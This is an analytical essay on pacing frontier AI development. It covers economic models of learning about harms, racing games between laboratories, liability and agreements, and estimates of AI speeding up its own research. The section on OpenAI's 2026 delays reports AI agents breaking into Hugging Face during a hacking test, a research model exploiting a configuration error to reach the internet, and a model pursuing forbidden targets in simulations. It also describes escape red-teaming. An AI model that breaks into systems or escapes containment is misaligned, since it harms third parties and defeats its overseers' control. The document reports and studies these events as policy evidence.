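Because of externalities, unregulated firms would adopt the technology too early, and sectors might adopt it in the wrong order. For example, a social media platform could profit from AI-written disinformation that is disastrous for a democracy. A uniform tax on the technology slows adoption in every sector but can't change the order. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore suggest a regulatory sandbox, in which low-damage sectors choose when to adopt and high-damage sectors have to wait until a set date.

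All of this rests on their simplifying assumption that society learns about the danger at the same speed however many sectors use the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and replaces it with learning by doing. His model has two periods, and if AI is harmful, the chance of finding out during the first equals the share of the economy using it.

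To see what this changes, take a benefit of 1 per period, damage of 4 if AI is harmful, and a weight of 0.9 on the second period. Without any learning, a regulator should allow AI only if she puts the chance of harm, $\mu$, below 25 per cent. With learning by doing, and if she can withdraw AI after bad news, full adoption is worth

$$1 - 4\mu + 0.9(1-\mu),$$

which is positive for any $\mu$ up to 39 per cent. At 30 per cent she would accept an expected loss of 0.2 now for an expected gain of 0.63 later.

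If she can't withdraw it, the answer moves towards the middle. A regulator who puts the chance of harm at 20 per cent would have allowed full adoption without learning, and should now hold it to about 69 per cent of the economy. One who puts it at 27 per cent would have allowed none, and should now allow about 45 per cent in order to find out. (These figures follow from Gans's expressions for welfare. Some of the solutions printed in his January 2024 draft contain slips in the algebra.)

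So the disagreement is largely about where harms become visible. Acemoglu and Lensman argue that people can recognise many misuses without widespread adoption, though they grant that people might learn something from early use in a few sectors, a case they leave to future work. Gans thinks laboratory tests work for things that behave the same way outside the laboratory, such as drugs or building materials, but less well when people change their behaviour in response. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of his paper, gives misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as examples of harms that are hard to assess without real use.

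That seems right for those three, but it doesn't carry over to a model whose main danger is that it can break into a well-protected network, because its developer can measure much of that ability before anyone else uses it. Gans says he is concerned with harms that have recent precedents, not with catastrophes. In the newspaper article *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans (2024) recommends small-scale experiments instead of a pause, while it is still possible to limit the damage. In his model, though, a small experiment has only a small chance of revealing anything, so the recommendation works best for harms that a well-designed trial is more likely to reveal than its size suggests.

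### The Collingridge dilemma

Trials also have to come at the right time. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that a new technology is easy to change before people understand its effects, but expensive and slow to change by the time they do. This is now called the Collingridge dilemma. In the terms used above, $\eta$ and knowledge both rise with adoption.

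According to *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a technology may become hard to reverse because people come to depend on what it provides, or because it permanently changes incentives, as nuclear weapons did for conflicts between great powers. Gans adds that by the time the harms of the dominant AI design surface, that design may be so far ahead that no safer alternative is ready. He suggests funding research on several designs early, even if only one is widely used.

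Collingridge advised preferring technologies and decisions that are easy to correct. For example, a developer could keep a model on its own servers instead of publishing the weights, and a hospital could keep staff who can work without the model. Such measures reduce the need to wait. If the company in the worked example could recover half of the 200 after discovering the harm, releasing now would be worth 17 instead of 7, and the advantage of waiting would shrink from 17.3 to 7.3.

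### OpenAI's delays in 2026

OpenAI delayed several pieces of work in 2026 for different purposes. In July, AI agents in one of its hacking tests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, said the company could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability in its next model, GPT-6 Astra. At that level, a model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human guidance.

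After the break-in, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company used the time to strengthen its training environments and extend its monitoring. This was mostly repair, which can justify a delay even if nobody learns anything. If repair cuts the chance of danger in the worked example from 10 to 5 per cent, waiting is worth $0.95 \times 27 - 0.05 \times 200$, or about 15.7.

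The company held back its largest planned training run for longer, in this case to get information. It planned to train and test at a smaller scale first to see how the models behaved and whether the safeguards worked. It restarted the run on 28 August, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported some results four days later. In simulated hacking tasks with tempting but forbidden targets, the older GPT-5.6 Sol went after those targets in 56 per cent of tests and Astra in none.

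The test results are useful evidence about Astra in a simulation, but weaker evidence about the future versions that the restarted run was meant to produce. OpenAI's August announcement did not name any result that would have kept the run on hold, so outsiders can't tell whether the tests could have changed the decision. Information that can't change a decision has no option value. The results also come from OpenAI itself. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) argues more generally that those best placed to learn about a technology's harms, such as private laboratories, have little reason to report them truthfully when they want to go further than the regulator does.

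The summer's repairs did not stop a research model from using a configuration error to get limited internet access in September. OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models, this time for 11 days. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems and fixed the weaknesses they found before resuming training on 1 October.

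This pause is the most likely to have taught OpenAI something, because the tests found faults it had not known about and it changed its systems as a result. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described training without live internet access as the responsible approach. There is less outside confirmation. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that the research organisations METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses in a review earlier in the year and had not verified OpenAI's fixes for them.

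The July break-in also shows that testing can cause the harm a company is testing for. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* accounts for this by requiring safeguards during development of a Critical model, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. Strictly, the "wait" column of the table should include this risk. If testing a dangerous model had a 5 per cent chance of causing the whole loss, waiting would be worth 23.3 instead of 24.3. This correction is small, but it grows with the model's abilities.

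### What limited access could reveal

When OpenAI announced on 1 September that Astra would soon be available, it limited the model's most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers. Security teams would get access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI expected its filters to block more legitimate work than it ultimately intended, and planned to adjust them. This is learning by doing in Gans's sense, because only real users can show how often a filter blocks legitimate work.

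Limited access also gives defenders time to find and repair flaws before attackers have a similar tool. There is some evidence that this happened, though it covers several models, not only Astra. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*, from November, reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency used OpenAI models to identify four flaws in software used by EU institutions, all of which have fixes. In a wider review that included other companies' models, the software's maintainers confirmed 95 per cent of the 88 suspected flaws they assessed.

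None of this is much evidence about misuse, because vetted defenders are not the people OpenAI is worried about. The evidence on misuse comes from laboratory tests, in which Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests meant to get round its safeguards, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor. Nobody yet knows how many criminals would try, or how persistent they would be. The trial is at least closer to the third row of the table than to the fourth, because customers use Astra on OpenAI's servers and the company can cut off a stolen account, whereas it could not recall stolen weights.

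Waiting also has drawbacks for defenders. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) reports security researchers' complaints that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers, who can use freely downloadable models with the safeguards removed. In the worked example, waiting stops being worthwhile when it eliminates about three quarters of the benefit. A delay of a few months probably wouldn't eliminate that much in most industries, but it might in one where attackers already have good tools.

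OpenAI also has a commercial reason to widen access. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI regards sales of defensive security tools as a critical source of revenue. On 5 November, OpenAI introduced a specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, again releasing it first to a limited number of customers. On 18 November, it cited GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model it holds back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards, and said that a model must pass a safety review before each new stage. If OpenAI published beforehand which results would cause a model to fail that review, outsiders could judge whether the extra time was for gathering information, fixing the model or neither.

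## Competition between developers and the cost of caution

Whether a developer can pause without falling too far behind depends on what its rivals do, and the same is true for each rival. Game theory, the study of choices that depend on other people's choices, can show when sensible companies will race despite having reason to pause, and what would stop them.

### A game between two laboratories

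Suppose two laboratories each decide whether to develop their next model carefully or fast. If both are careful, each earns 50 and the chance of a disaster is 2 per cent. If only one moves fast, it earns 80, the other earns 20, and the chance of a disaster is 10 per cent. If both move fast, neither gains an advantage, so each earns 50, but the chance of a disaster is 20 per cent. A disaster costs both laboratories the same amount, whoever caused it. The table gives a laboratory's expected payoff.

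| Own choice, rival's choice | A disaster costs each laboratory 200 | A disaster costs each laboratory 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Careful, careful | 46 | 40 |
| Fast, careful | 60 | 30 |
| Careful, fast | 0 | −30 |
| Fast, fast | 10 | −50 |

If the cost is 200, a laboratory does better by moving fast, whatever its rival does. Both therefore move fast and get 10 each, although they would get 46 each if both were cautious. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a term Axios applied to the AI companies in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). If the cost is 500, a laboratory does better by being cautious, whatever its rival does, so both are cautious without needing an agreement.

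The profits and probabilities are the same in both columns, and each laboratory acts on what it believes a disaster would cost. Evidence of danger can therefore turn a race into mutual caution, but only if it convinces both laboratories. If one believes a disaster would cost 200 and the other believes 500, the first moves fast and the second stays careful and expects to lose 30. This gives a laboratory a reason to publish evidence of danger. If both put the cost between 300 and 375, each wants to move fast while the other stays careful.

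All this assumes that each laboratory's haste adds to the risk. Suppose instead that one fast laboratory is enough to raise the risk to 20 per cent. A laboratory with a fast rival then gains 30 by speeding up too, however bad the disaster would be. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which the fear of coming second leads every developer to deploy as if the danger did not exist. In the two-laboratory game, however, if a disaster would mean a loss of 500, caution is still better for a laboratory that thinks there is more than a one in three chance that its rival is careful. It mainly needs a reason to trust its rival.

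*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that those who urge states to race overestimate the benefits of winning and overlook how racing makes an opponent more likely to race. If this is right, even a state that cares only about itself may do better by holding back.

### Racing to the precipice

Real laboratories can choose any degree of caution, and they differ in capability. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models both features. Each of $n$ teams has a random capability $c$ between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 and 1. The team with the highest $c - s$ builds the first powerful AI, which works with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, a disaster is worth 0 to everyone, and a rival's success is worth $1 - e$, where $e$ is the level of enmity.

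If nobody knows any team's capability, a team that cuts its safety by a small amount $\varepsilon$ raises its chance of winning by $\varepsilon/\mu$. Winning instead of losing is worth $se$. But the cut also makes its own AI more dangerous in the $1/n$ of cases where it would have won anyway. The two effects balance at

$$s = \frac{\mu}{en},$$

or at full safety if this exceeds 1.

Now suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability and the leader is ahead by $\Delta$. If the leader chooses safety $s$, the runner-up can overtake only by choosing safety just below $s - \Delta$, which is then its chance of success. With enmity $e$, staying behind is worth $s(1-e)$ to the runner-up. Overtaking is better for it whenever $s > \Delta/e$, so the leader can't choose more safety than $\Delta/e$ without being overtaken. If enmity is 1 and the lead is 0.1, the leader wins with a safety level of 0.1,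 which means a 90 per cent chance of disaster.

The formulas give these chances of disaster when $\mu = 2$:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In the model, teams that don't know their own or their rivals' capabilities choose the same safety level whether the race is close or lopsided. A team that knows it is weak tries to compensate by taking risks, and two teams that know they are close cut safety drastically. Reducing enmity between teams improves safety in every version of the model, and merging teams usually does too.

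The result depends partly on the rule that the highest score wins, however small the margin. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, give a small lead less weight. They also point out that states may compete less if they discover that their capabilities are far apart. In their model, public knowledge of capabilities is generally less risky than private knowledge. Both models deal with knowledge of what rivals can build, but a laboratory needs to know how careful its rivals are before it can trust them.

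### When safety research backfires

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, ask when states deploy a technology before they have learned to make it safe. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the state that is behind is not very capable, that state holds back unless it catches up with the leader. Its restraint is much less reliable when it is capable and the rivalry is bitter.

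Safety research can weaken developers' restraint by making haste less dangerous. In the two-laboratory game with a disaster cost of 500, both laboratories are careful and the risk is 2 per cent. If safety research then halves every risk, a laboratory with a careful rival gets 55 from moving fast and 45 from being careful. With a fast rival, it gets 0 from moving fast and −5 from being careful. Both laboratories therefore race, and the risk rises from 2 to 10 per cent. With both racing, the research would have to cut every risk by more than nine tenths to bring the risk below the original 2 per cent.

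The laboratories are already racing when the cost is 200, and the same research lowers the risk from 20 per cent to 10. So safety research is most likely to backfire where fear was holding developers back. Research that makes caution quicker avoids this problem. If a careful laboratory facing a fast one earned 40 instead of 20, and the fast one earned 60 instead of 80, caution would be the better choice even at a cost of 200. A funder worried about a race could therefore favour work that shortens safety testing.

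### What each remedy changes

At a cost of 200, a laboratory gains 14 by moving fast against a careful rival and 10 by moving fast against a fast one. A penalty on speed must therefore exceed 14 to make caution the better choice against either rival.

**Liability.** If courts made a fast laboratory pay a further 150 after a disaster, the expected cost of that payment would be 15 against a careful rival and 30 against a fast one, and caution would be the better choice. If careful laboratories had to pay as well, the payment would have to exceed 175 to have the same effect, because being careful would no longer exempt them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, favours the fault-based version in passages that the blogger thezvi quotes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He wants AI companies to pay for harm when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they have complied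 with AI legislation. He doesn't think liability is enough alone, and it can't be enough for a disaster that bankrupts the company or destroys the courts.

Insurance can turn the possible payment into a premium that the laboratory pays now, whether or not anything goes wrong. If a fast laboratory pays 15 more than a careful one, it has the same reason to slow down and can't use bankruptcy to avoid paying. But if every laboratory pays the same premium, insurance gives them less reason to be careful, because the insurer covers the harm their haste causes. To set different premiums, the insurer has to see how each laboratory works and estimate its risk from few past disasters.

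If auditors catch a fast laboratory half the time, a fine of only 30 is enough to deter it, because the laboratory pays the fine before any disaster happens. How often they catch it depends on how much access they have. thezvi doubts that a company would find it hard to game required risk reports.

**Verified agreements.** Suppose the laboratories play the game repeatedly and agree to be careful as long as both are. A cheat gains 14 a round until its rival notices, and afterwards both race and it loses 36 a round. If each round counts $w$ times as much as the one before, and noticing takes $d$ rounds, cheating does not pay when

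$$14(1 - w^d) < 36\,w^d, \quad \text{or} \quad w^d > 0.28.$$

With $w = 0.7$, the agreement holds with a delay of three rounds but not four. The calculation treats a disaster as harmful but not final, and it fails if a developer can win the race outright by cheating for a few rounds.

An agreement can also compensate the laggard for holding back. In Stafford and Trager's *The IAEA Solution* (2022), the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards of being first are high, such a pact holds only if the gap between the rivals is neither too small nor too large. A windfall clause, a company's promise to give away part of any enormous profits, instead reduces the prize for winning. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) studies such clauses with a model that builds on Armstrong and colleagues'. If the winner had to give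 away 20 of its 80, moving fast against a careful rival would be worth 40, less than the 46 from caution.

**Permission under competition law.** An agreement between developers to slow down may be illegal in the United States. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) raised the problem in June, before any company had proposed definite terms. According to *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, courts treat a bare agreement among competitors to restrict output as illegal in itself, and a safety motive would probably not make it legal. When the restriction is part of a legitimate collaboration, courts weigh its benefits against its harms, so joint safety research with separate development timetables looks much less risky legally. If the laboratories in the game expected lawsuits to cost them more than 36 each, they would rather race than agree. An exemption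 from competition law would remove that cost but would not stop a laboratory from cheating on the agreement.

### The missile gap and arms control

Companies and states respond to the race they believe they are in. Han and co-authors, who model rewards and punishments for developers, warn that belief in a race can lead people to cut corners whether or not the race is real. In the late 1950s, American intelligence agencies forecast that the Soviet Union would have as many as 500 intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s, and John F. Kennedy campaigned for president on this "missile gap". Satellite photographs then showed that the United States was ahead, and in September 1961 the official estimate was 10 to 25 Soviet launchers. The United States still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

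Better information revealed a large lead in this case, but the building continued. Politicians who have promised to close a gap may find it hard to stop when the gap disappears.

There is better evidence for a close race in AI, at least within the United States. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei estimates that American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. The Chinese figure deserves more suspicion because outsiders can test the models that Chinese companies release but not the ones they are still developing. American analysts were in roughly the same position before the satellites.

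Arms control advanced where governments could check each other. *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* (2022) recounts the failure of the Baruch Plan, an early American proposal for international control of nuclear technology. Test bans and a non-proliferation regime followed. The 1963 test ban covered explosions in the air, under water and in space, which other states could detect from a distance. It left out underground tests, which were hard to tell from earthquakes without on-site inspections. The first SALT agreements (1972) limited missile launchers, which satellites could count, but not the number of warheads on each missile, and both sides added warheads. The Biological Weapons Convention of the same year had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a large weapons programme in breach of it.

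Arms control agreements were easiest to verify when they covered large objects that took years to build, because each side could count the other's and respond before any cheating gave an advantage. Data centres, like missile silos, are large and slow to build. But satellite images can't show whether a data centre is training a forbidden model or serving customers, and they can't reveal a better algorithm. An agreement on the pace of AI development would therefore need inspectors inside the companies, and those inspectors would also see trade secrets.

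### Pacing the frontier in 2026

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for handling dangerous models, Anthropic used to promise to pause whenever safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped that promise, and Anthropic no longer commits to pausing if it lacks a significant lead over competitors. This is close to the leader's rule in *Racing to the Precipice*, where the leading team's safety can't exceed $\Delta/e$, its capability lead divided by the enmity between teams. The change is an understandable response to rivals who won't stop, but if all the laboratories adopted the same rule while only a few months apart, none would have to pause.

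On 28 July, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, they asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. Fortune noted that the tools were for use only if a slowdown became necessary. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, so each company could see that senior people at its rivals shared its worries, but not what any company would give up because of them.

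Amodei went further on 12 September in an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". He argued that AI was beginning to speed up its own development and that a more capable version of the Hugging Face swarm could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. An extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities, spent on alignment, could greatly reduce the risk, he wrote in a passage quoted by The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He proposed three steps:

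1. Each company gives outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support where the law requires it.
3. Democracies seek agreement with authoritarian states, possibly including a speed limit on AI that improves itself.

Of the three steps, Anthropic committed only to letting outside evaluators check its work. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) objected that letting others check a company's work is not slowing down. That is true, but evaluators could help detect cheating sooner, and the other two steps would be of little use without that. Evaluators' access is already a problem. thezvi reports that the laboratories have not given them everything an employee would see, partly to protect intellectual property.

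Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support, and Altman matched the commitment on evaluators. President Trump refused a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. His government nevertheless set up an incident hotline with China later that month. It also produced a voluntary accord with AI companies that, according to Amodei, recommends steps similar to embedded evaluators.

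By 30 November, Anthropic had slowed some of its own work. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei announced that it had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Anthropic also stopped using each new frontier model for research on more capable successors during the model's first 14 days. Amodei wants Congress to require all frontier developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model for this research.

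He also argues that a company can gain enough from caution to offset the competitive disadvantage. Recruits who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice tell the companies they turned down, which then take an interest in the practice. For this to hold in the two-laboratory game, a careful laboratory would have to gain more than 14 from better recruits and customers. thezvi replies that Anthropic must stay near the front to have this influence, and that staying there also pushes others to go faster.

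Outsiders can't easily confirm the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the day training starts. It accepts that there was some delay, because Anthropic had already disclosed one of more than a month in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. Anthropic also released new models ten days before its shares began trading, and Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

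OpenAI published its own proposal on the same day as Amodei's second essay. The proposal calls for developers to show adequate safeguards before passing successive capability thresholds. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, OpenAI complained that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether rivals follow comparable standards. It will publish its progress in perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. But this would inform rivals about OpenAI's capabilities, and in *Racing to the Precipice* such knowledge can make a close race more dangerous. Publishing evaluators' findings about OpenAI's safeguards would do more to solve the problem it complained about.

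### The case against coordination

A safety agreement can look like a cartel from outside. In the two-laboratory game, mutual caution raises each laboratory's payoff from 10 to 46, and cartels also aim to raise their members' profits. Customers wait longer for better models and may pay more. On 18 September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI (Musk's AI company) and Google for agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products. The complaint relies almost entirely on executives' public statements and does not allege that their safety concerns are fake (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). As evidence of intent, the plaintiffs cite Altman's statement that OpenAI would not wait for an antitrust exemption.

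Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption a ruse. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that costly rules would protect Anthropic and other established companies from newcomers, and finds personal and financial ties between Anthropic and its preferred evaluators. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that commercial pressure makes the risks worse. But he doubts that an industry should police itself, especially when the company proposing the plan is winning.

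These objections are strongest against a private agreement whose members set their own limits. They are weaker against a law that applies to every frontier developer and has officials check compliance, which is the direction Amodei has taken. However, the regulator may be incompetent or captured by the companies it supervises. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, complained that Amodei had written pages about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who would control it. Common Dreams reported that Representative Greg Casar thinks Amodei's plan does too little, and that he and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a ban on superintelligent AI.

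Foreign rivals are a problem for American legislation too. A six-week delay uses up 12 to 23 per cent of a six-to-twelve-month lead. A 90-day wait for each new model could, at worst, use up the whole lead in two to four generations, though the loss would probably be smaller because researchers could keep using the previous model in the meantime. Amodei would protect the lead with export controls on chips and stronger defences against model theft.

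But those measures also make an agreement with China harder. *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's first essay an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. In Stafford and Trager's pact, the leader offers technology to the laggard in return for restraint. Amodei would have China limit how fast it develops AI while the United States kept restricting its access to chips, so he would need to offer something else, perhaps help with safety research or a share in the benefits.

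## Estimating whether AI is speeding up its own development

The more a new model would have helped developers with their research, the more Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would slow them down. If the model saves each researcher an hour a week, the wait hardly matters, but if every model greatly speeds up work on its successor, the wait interrupts a powerful feedback loop. AI R&D acceleration, the speed-up of AI research caused by AI itself, is therefore one of the most important quantities in the field, but it is very hard to measure.

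### Decisions that depend on the estimate

Anthropic tests its models against a safety threshold for AI speeding up its own development, which it sets at a sustained doubling of the pace of AI progress. Governments need estimates of this speedup to know how much time they have to act. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) reports that some economic models predict automated research would compress many years of progress into months. If they are right, a licensing authority that takes three years to set up would be too late.

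IFP, an American think tank, proposes that governments decide in advance which kinds of automated research become too risky, and at what level. If companies passed that level, governments would reward them for moving computing power and staff to other work, such as new applications. Officials could apply this rule only if they could tell when a company had passed that level. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Anthropic has raised the idea of a "fire drill" to test how company leaders, boards and governments would make decisions during a sudden acceleration.

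The effect of a training pause depends on the same estimate. On 7 August, OpenAI restricted work on Astra to its more secure research systems. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) shows that the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59 per cent in the following week. But researchers used more for other models, which offset about 85 per cent of the fall, so the restriction left little computing power unused. It slowed the company's progress only to the extent that work on Astra was more valuable than the work that replaced it.

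### When growth feeds on itself

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) starts from Charles Jones's 1995 model of research and growth. Let $S$ be the quality of AI software, which doubles when researchers can train an equally good model with half the computing power. Between 2019 and 2026, better methods cut the training needed to match GPT-2, an early language model, by a factor of about 700.

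Software improves at a rate that depends on research effort $R$ and on how good the software already is:

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = S^{1-b}R^a.$$

The exponent $a$ describes how much extra effort helps. If $a$ is 0.7, 1 per cent more effort produces 0.7 per cent more improvement, perhaps because researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent $b$ describes how much harder improvements become once researchers have found the easy ones. Dividing by $S$ gives the growth rate:

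$$\frac{1}{S}\frac{dS}{dt} = \frac{R^a}{S^b}.$$

If effort stays constant and $b$ is positive, growth slows down as software improves. Industries from farming to semiconductors have followed this pattern, needing more and more research to keep up the same rate of progress.

Suppose AI does all the research, and effort rises in proportion to software quality because the same chips can run more or better AI researchers. Then $R = S$ in suitable units, and the growth rate becomes $S^{a-b}$. This rate rises with $S$ only if $a$ is greater than $b$.

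The time for one doubling follows from adding up the time spent at each level between $S$ and $2S$:

$$T = \int_S^{2S}\frac{dx}{x^{1+a-b}} \propto S^{b-a}.$$

Since $S$ is twice as large at the start of the next doubling, that doubling takes $2^{b-a}$ times as long. With $b = 1$, this is $2^{0.3}$, or about 1.23, if $a = 0.7$, and $2^{-0.2}$, or about 0.87, if $a = 1.2$. Such small differences soon add up:

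| $a$, with $b = 1$ | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings if the first takes a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.23 | 30 years |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 0.87 | 5.8 years |

Ten doublings would make software about a thousand times as efficient. In the last row, the formula gives infinitely many doublings within 7.7 years. That can't happen, so the exponents would have to change at some point, but nobody knows how far software could improve before then.

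Full automation can give research a large one-off boost without making each improvement arrive sooner than the last. In the first row, AI does all the research and progress still slows down. This is a counterexample to the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 claim that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion.

### Computing power as a bottleneck

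The equation treats effort as a single quantity, but AI researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that OpenAI used only 10 per cent of its research computing in 2024 for the final training of its products, and the rest for experiments and other training. A million AI researchers with no more chips than before might spend most of their time waiting for results.

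How serious this is depends on the elasticity of substitution, written $\sigma$, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If researchers become 1 per cent cheaper relative to computing power, a cost-conscious laboratory raises its ratio of researchers to computing power by $\sigma$ per cent. A common formula gives research labour $L$ (human or AI) and experimental computing power $E$ equal weight:

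$$R = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}L^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}E^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = 1 - \frac{1}{\sigma}.$$

At $\sigma = 1$, the formula becomes $R = \sqrt{LE}$. The table shows the factor by which research effort grows when a laboratory adds labour but no computing power.

| $\sigma$ | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | 10,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
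| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 100 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 2,550 |

When $\sigma$ is below 1, effort has a ceiling no matter how many AI researchers a laboratory runs. The ceiling is 2 when $\sigma = 0.5$ but 512 when $\sigma = 0.9$, which may be too high to matter for a long time. The argument that limited computing power will prevent an acceleration therefore requires $\sigma$ to be well below 1.

Estimates of $\sigma$ conflict. In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, two of Cunningham's co-authors, tried to infer it from changes in the relative prices of researchers and computing power. In one version of their analysis, the two inputs could easily replace each other, but in another, which allowed for experiments having to grow with the largest models, they could hardly do so at all. Cunningham and colleagues call the results inconclusive.

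The dispute is about whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. Some evidence suggests they can't. One study cited in the paper found that methods for the first stage of training had improved 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones, so some of the gains may require ever larger training runs. However, companies that expected more chips every year had good reason to look for methods that work best at large scale. If chips became scarce, they might find methods that suit small training runs instead.

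METR tested a related limit using a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that interviews with two leading contributors suggested each 1 per cent gain in speed took about 16 hours of human work, or roughly 2,500 dollars. METR then gave six AI models up to 10,000 dollars each to improve on an already highly optimised record. The models found a few improvements cheaply, but progress mostly stopped after a few thousand dollars. This suggests that, at least on this task, extra AI labour soon runs out of easy improvements, and human researchers were still better at finding the hard ones.

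### A first calculation

Cunningham, who left OpenAI for METR, and his eight co-authors draw AI development as a diagram of arrows, each labelled with an elasticity (the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1 per cent). Multiplying the elasticities around a loop gives the strength of the feedback. In the notation used above, with $C$ for AI capabilities, progress accelerates without any growth in staff or computing power if

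$$\frac{a}{b} \times \varepsilon_{R,C} \times \varepsilon_{C,S} > 1.$$

Here $\varepsilon_{C,S}$ is the effect of better software on capabilities, and $\varepsilon_{R,C}$ is the effect of capabilities on research effort. The simpler condition, $a > b$, assumes that their product is 1.

We can estimate the ratio $a/b$ from historical growth rates. When software improves at a steady rate, $a$ times the growth rate of research effort must equal $b$ times the growth rate of software quality, so $a/b$ is the growth rate of software quality divided by that of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that software efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year, which makes the ratio about 1.

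The paper measures capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many tests. Tripling software efficiency adds about seven points. For the loop to sustain itself, those seven points must in turn roughly triple research effort, or increase it by 15 per cent per point by the paper's estimate.

To estimate how close AI's feedback into its own development is to sustaining itself, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released with Anthropic's first coding agent in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Early estimates of how much AI sped up engineers were not clearly above zero, but by April 2026 Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that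 the feedback was not yet self-sustaining, though it seemed to be getting stronger.

The margin is less secure than it looks, although some corrections would widen it. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and it covers only people's work, which is one part of research effort. If salaries make up a third of research costs, as one estimate for training suggests, a fourfold gain in labour productivity raises total effort by about 60 per cent, or 3 per cent per point.

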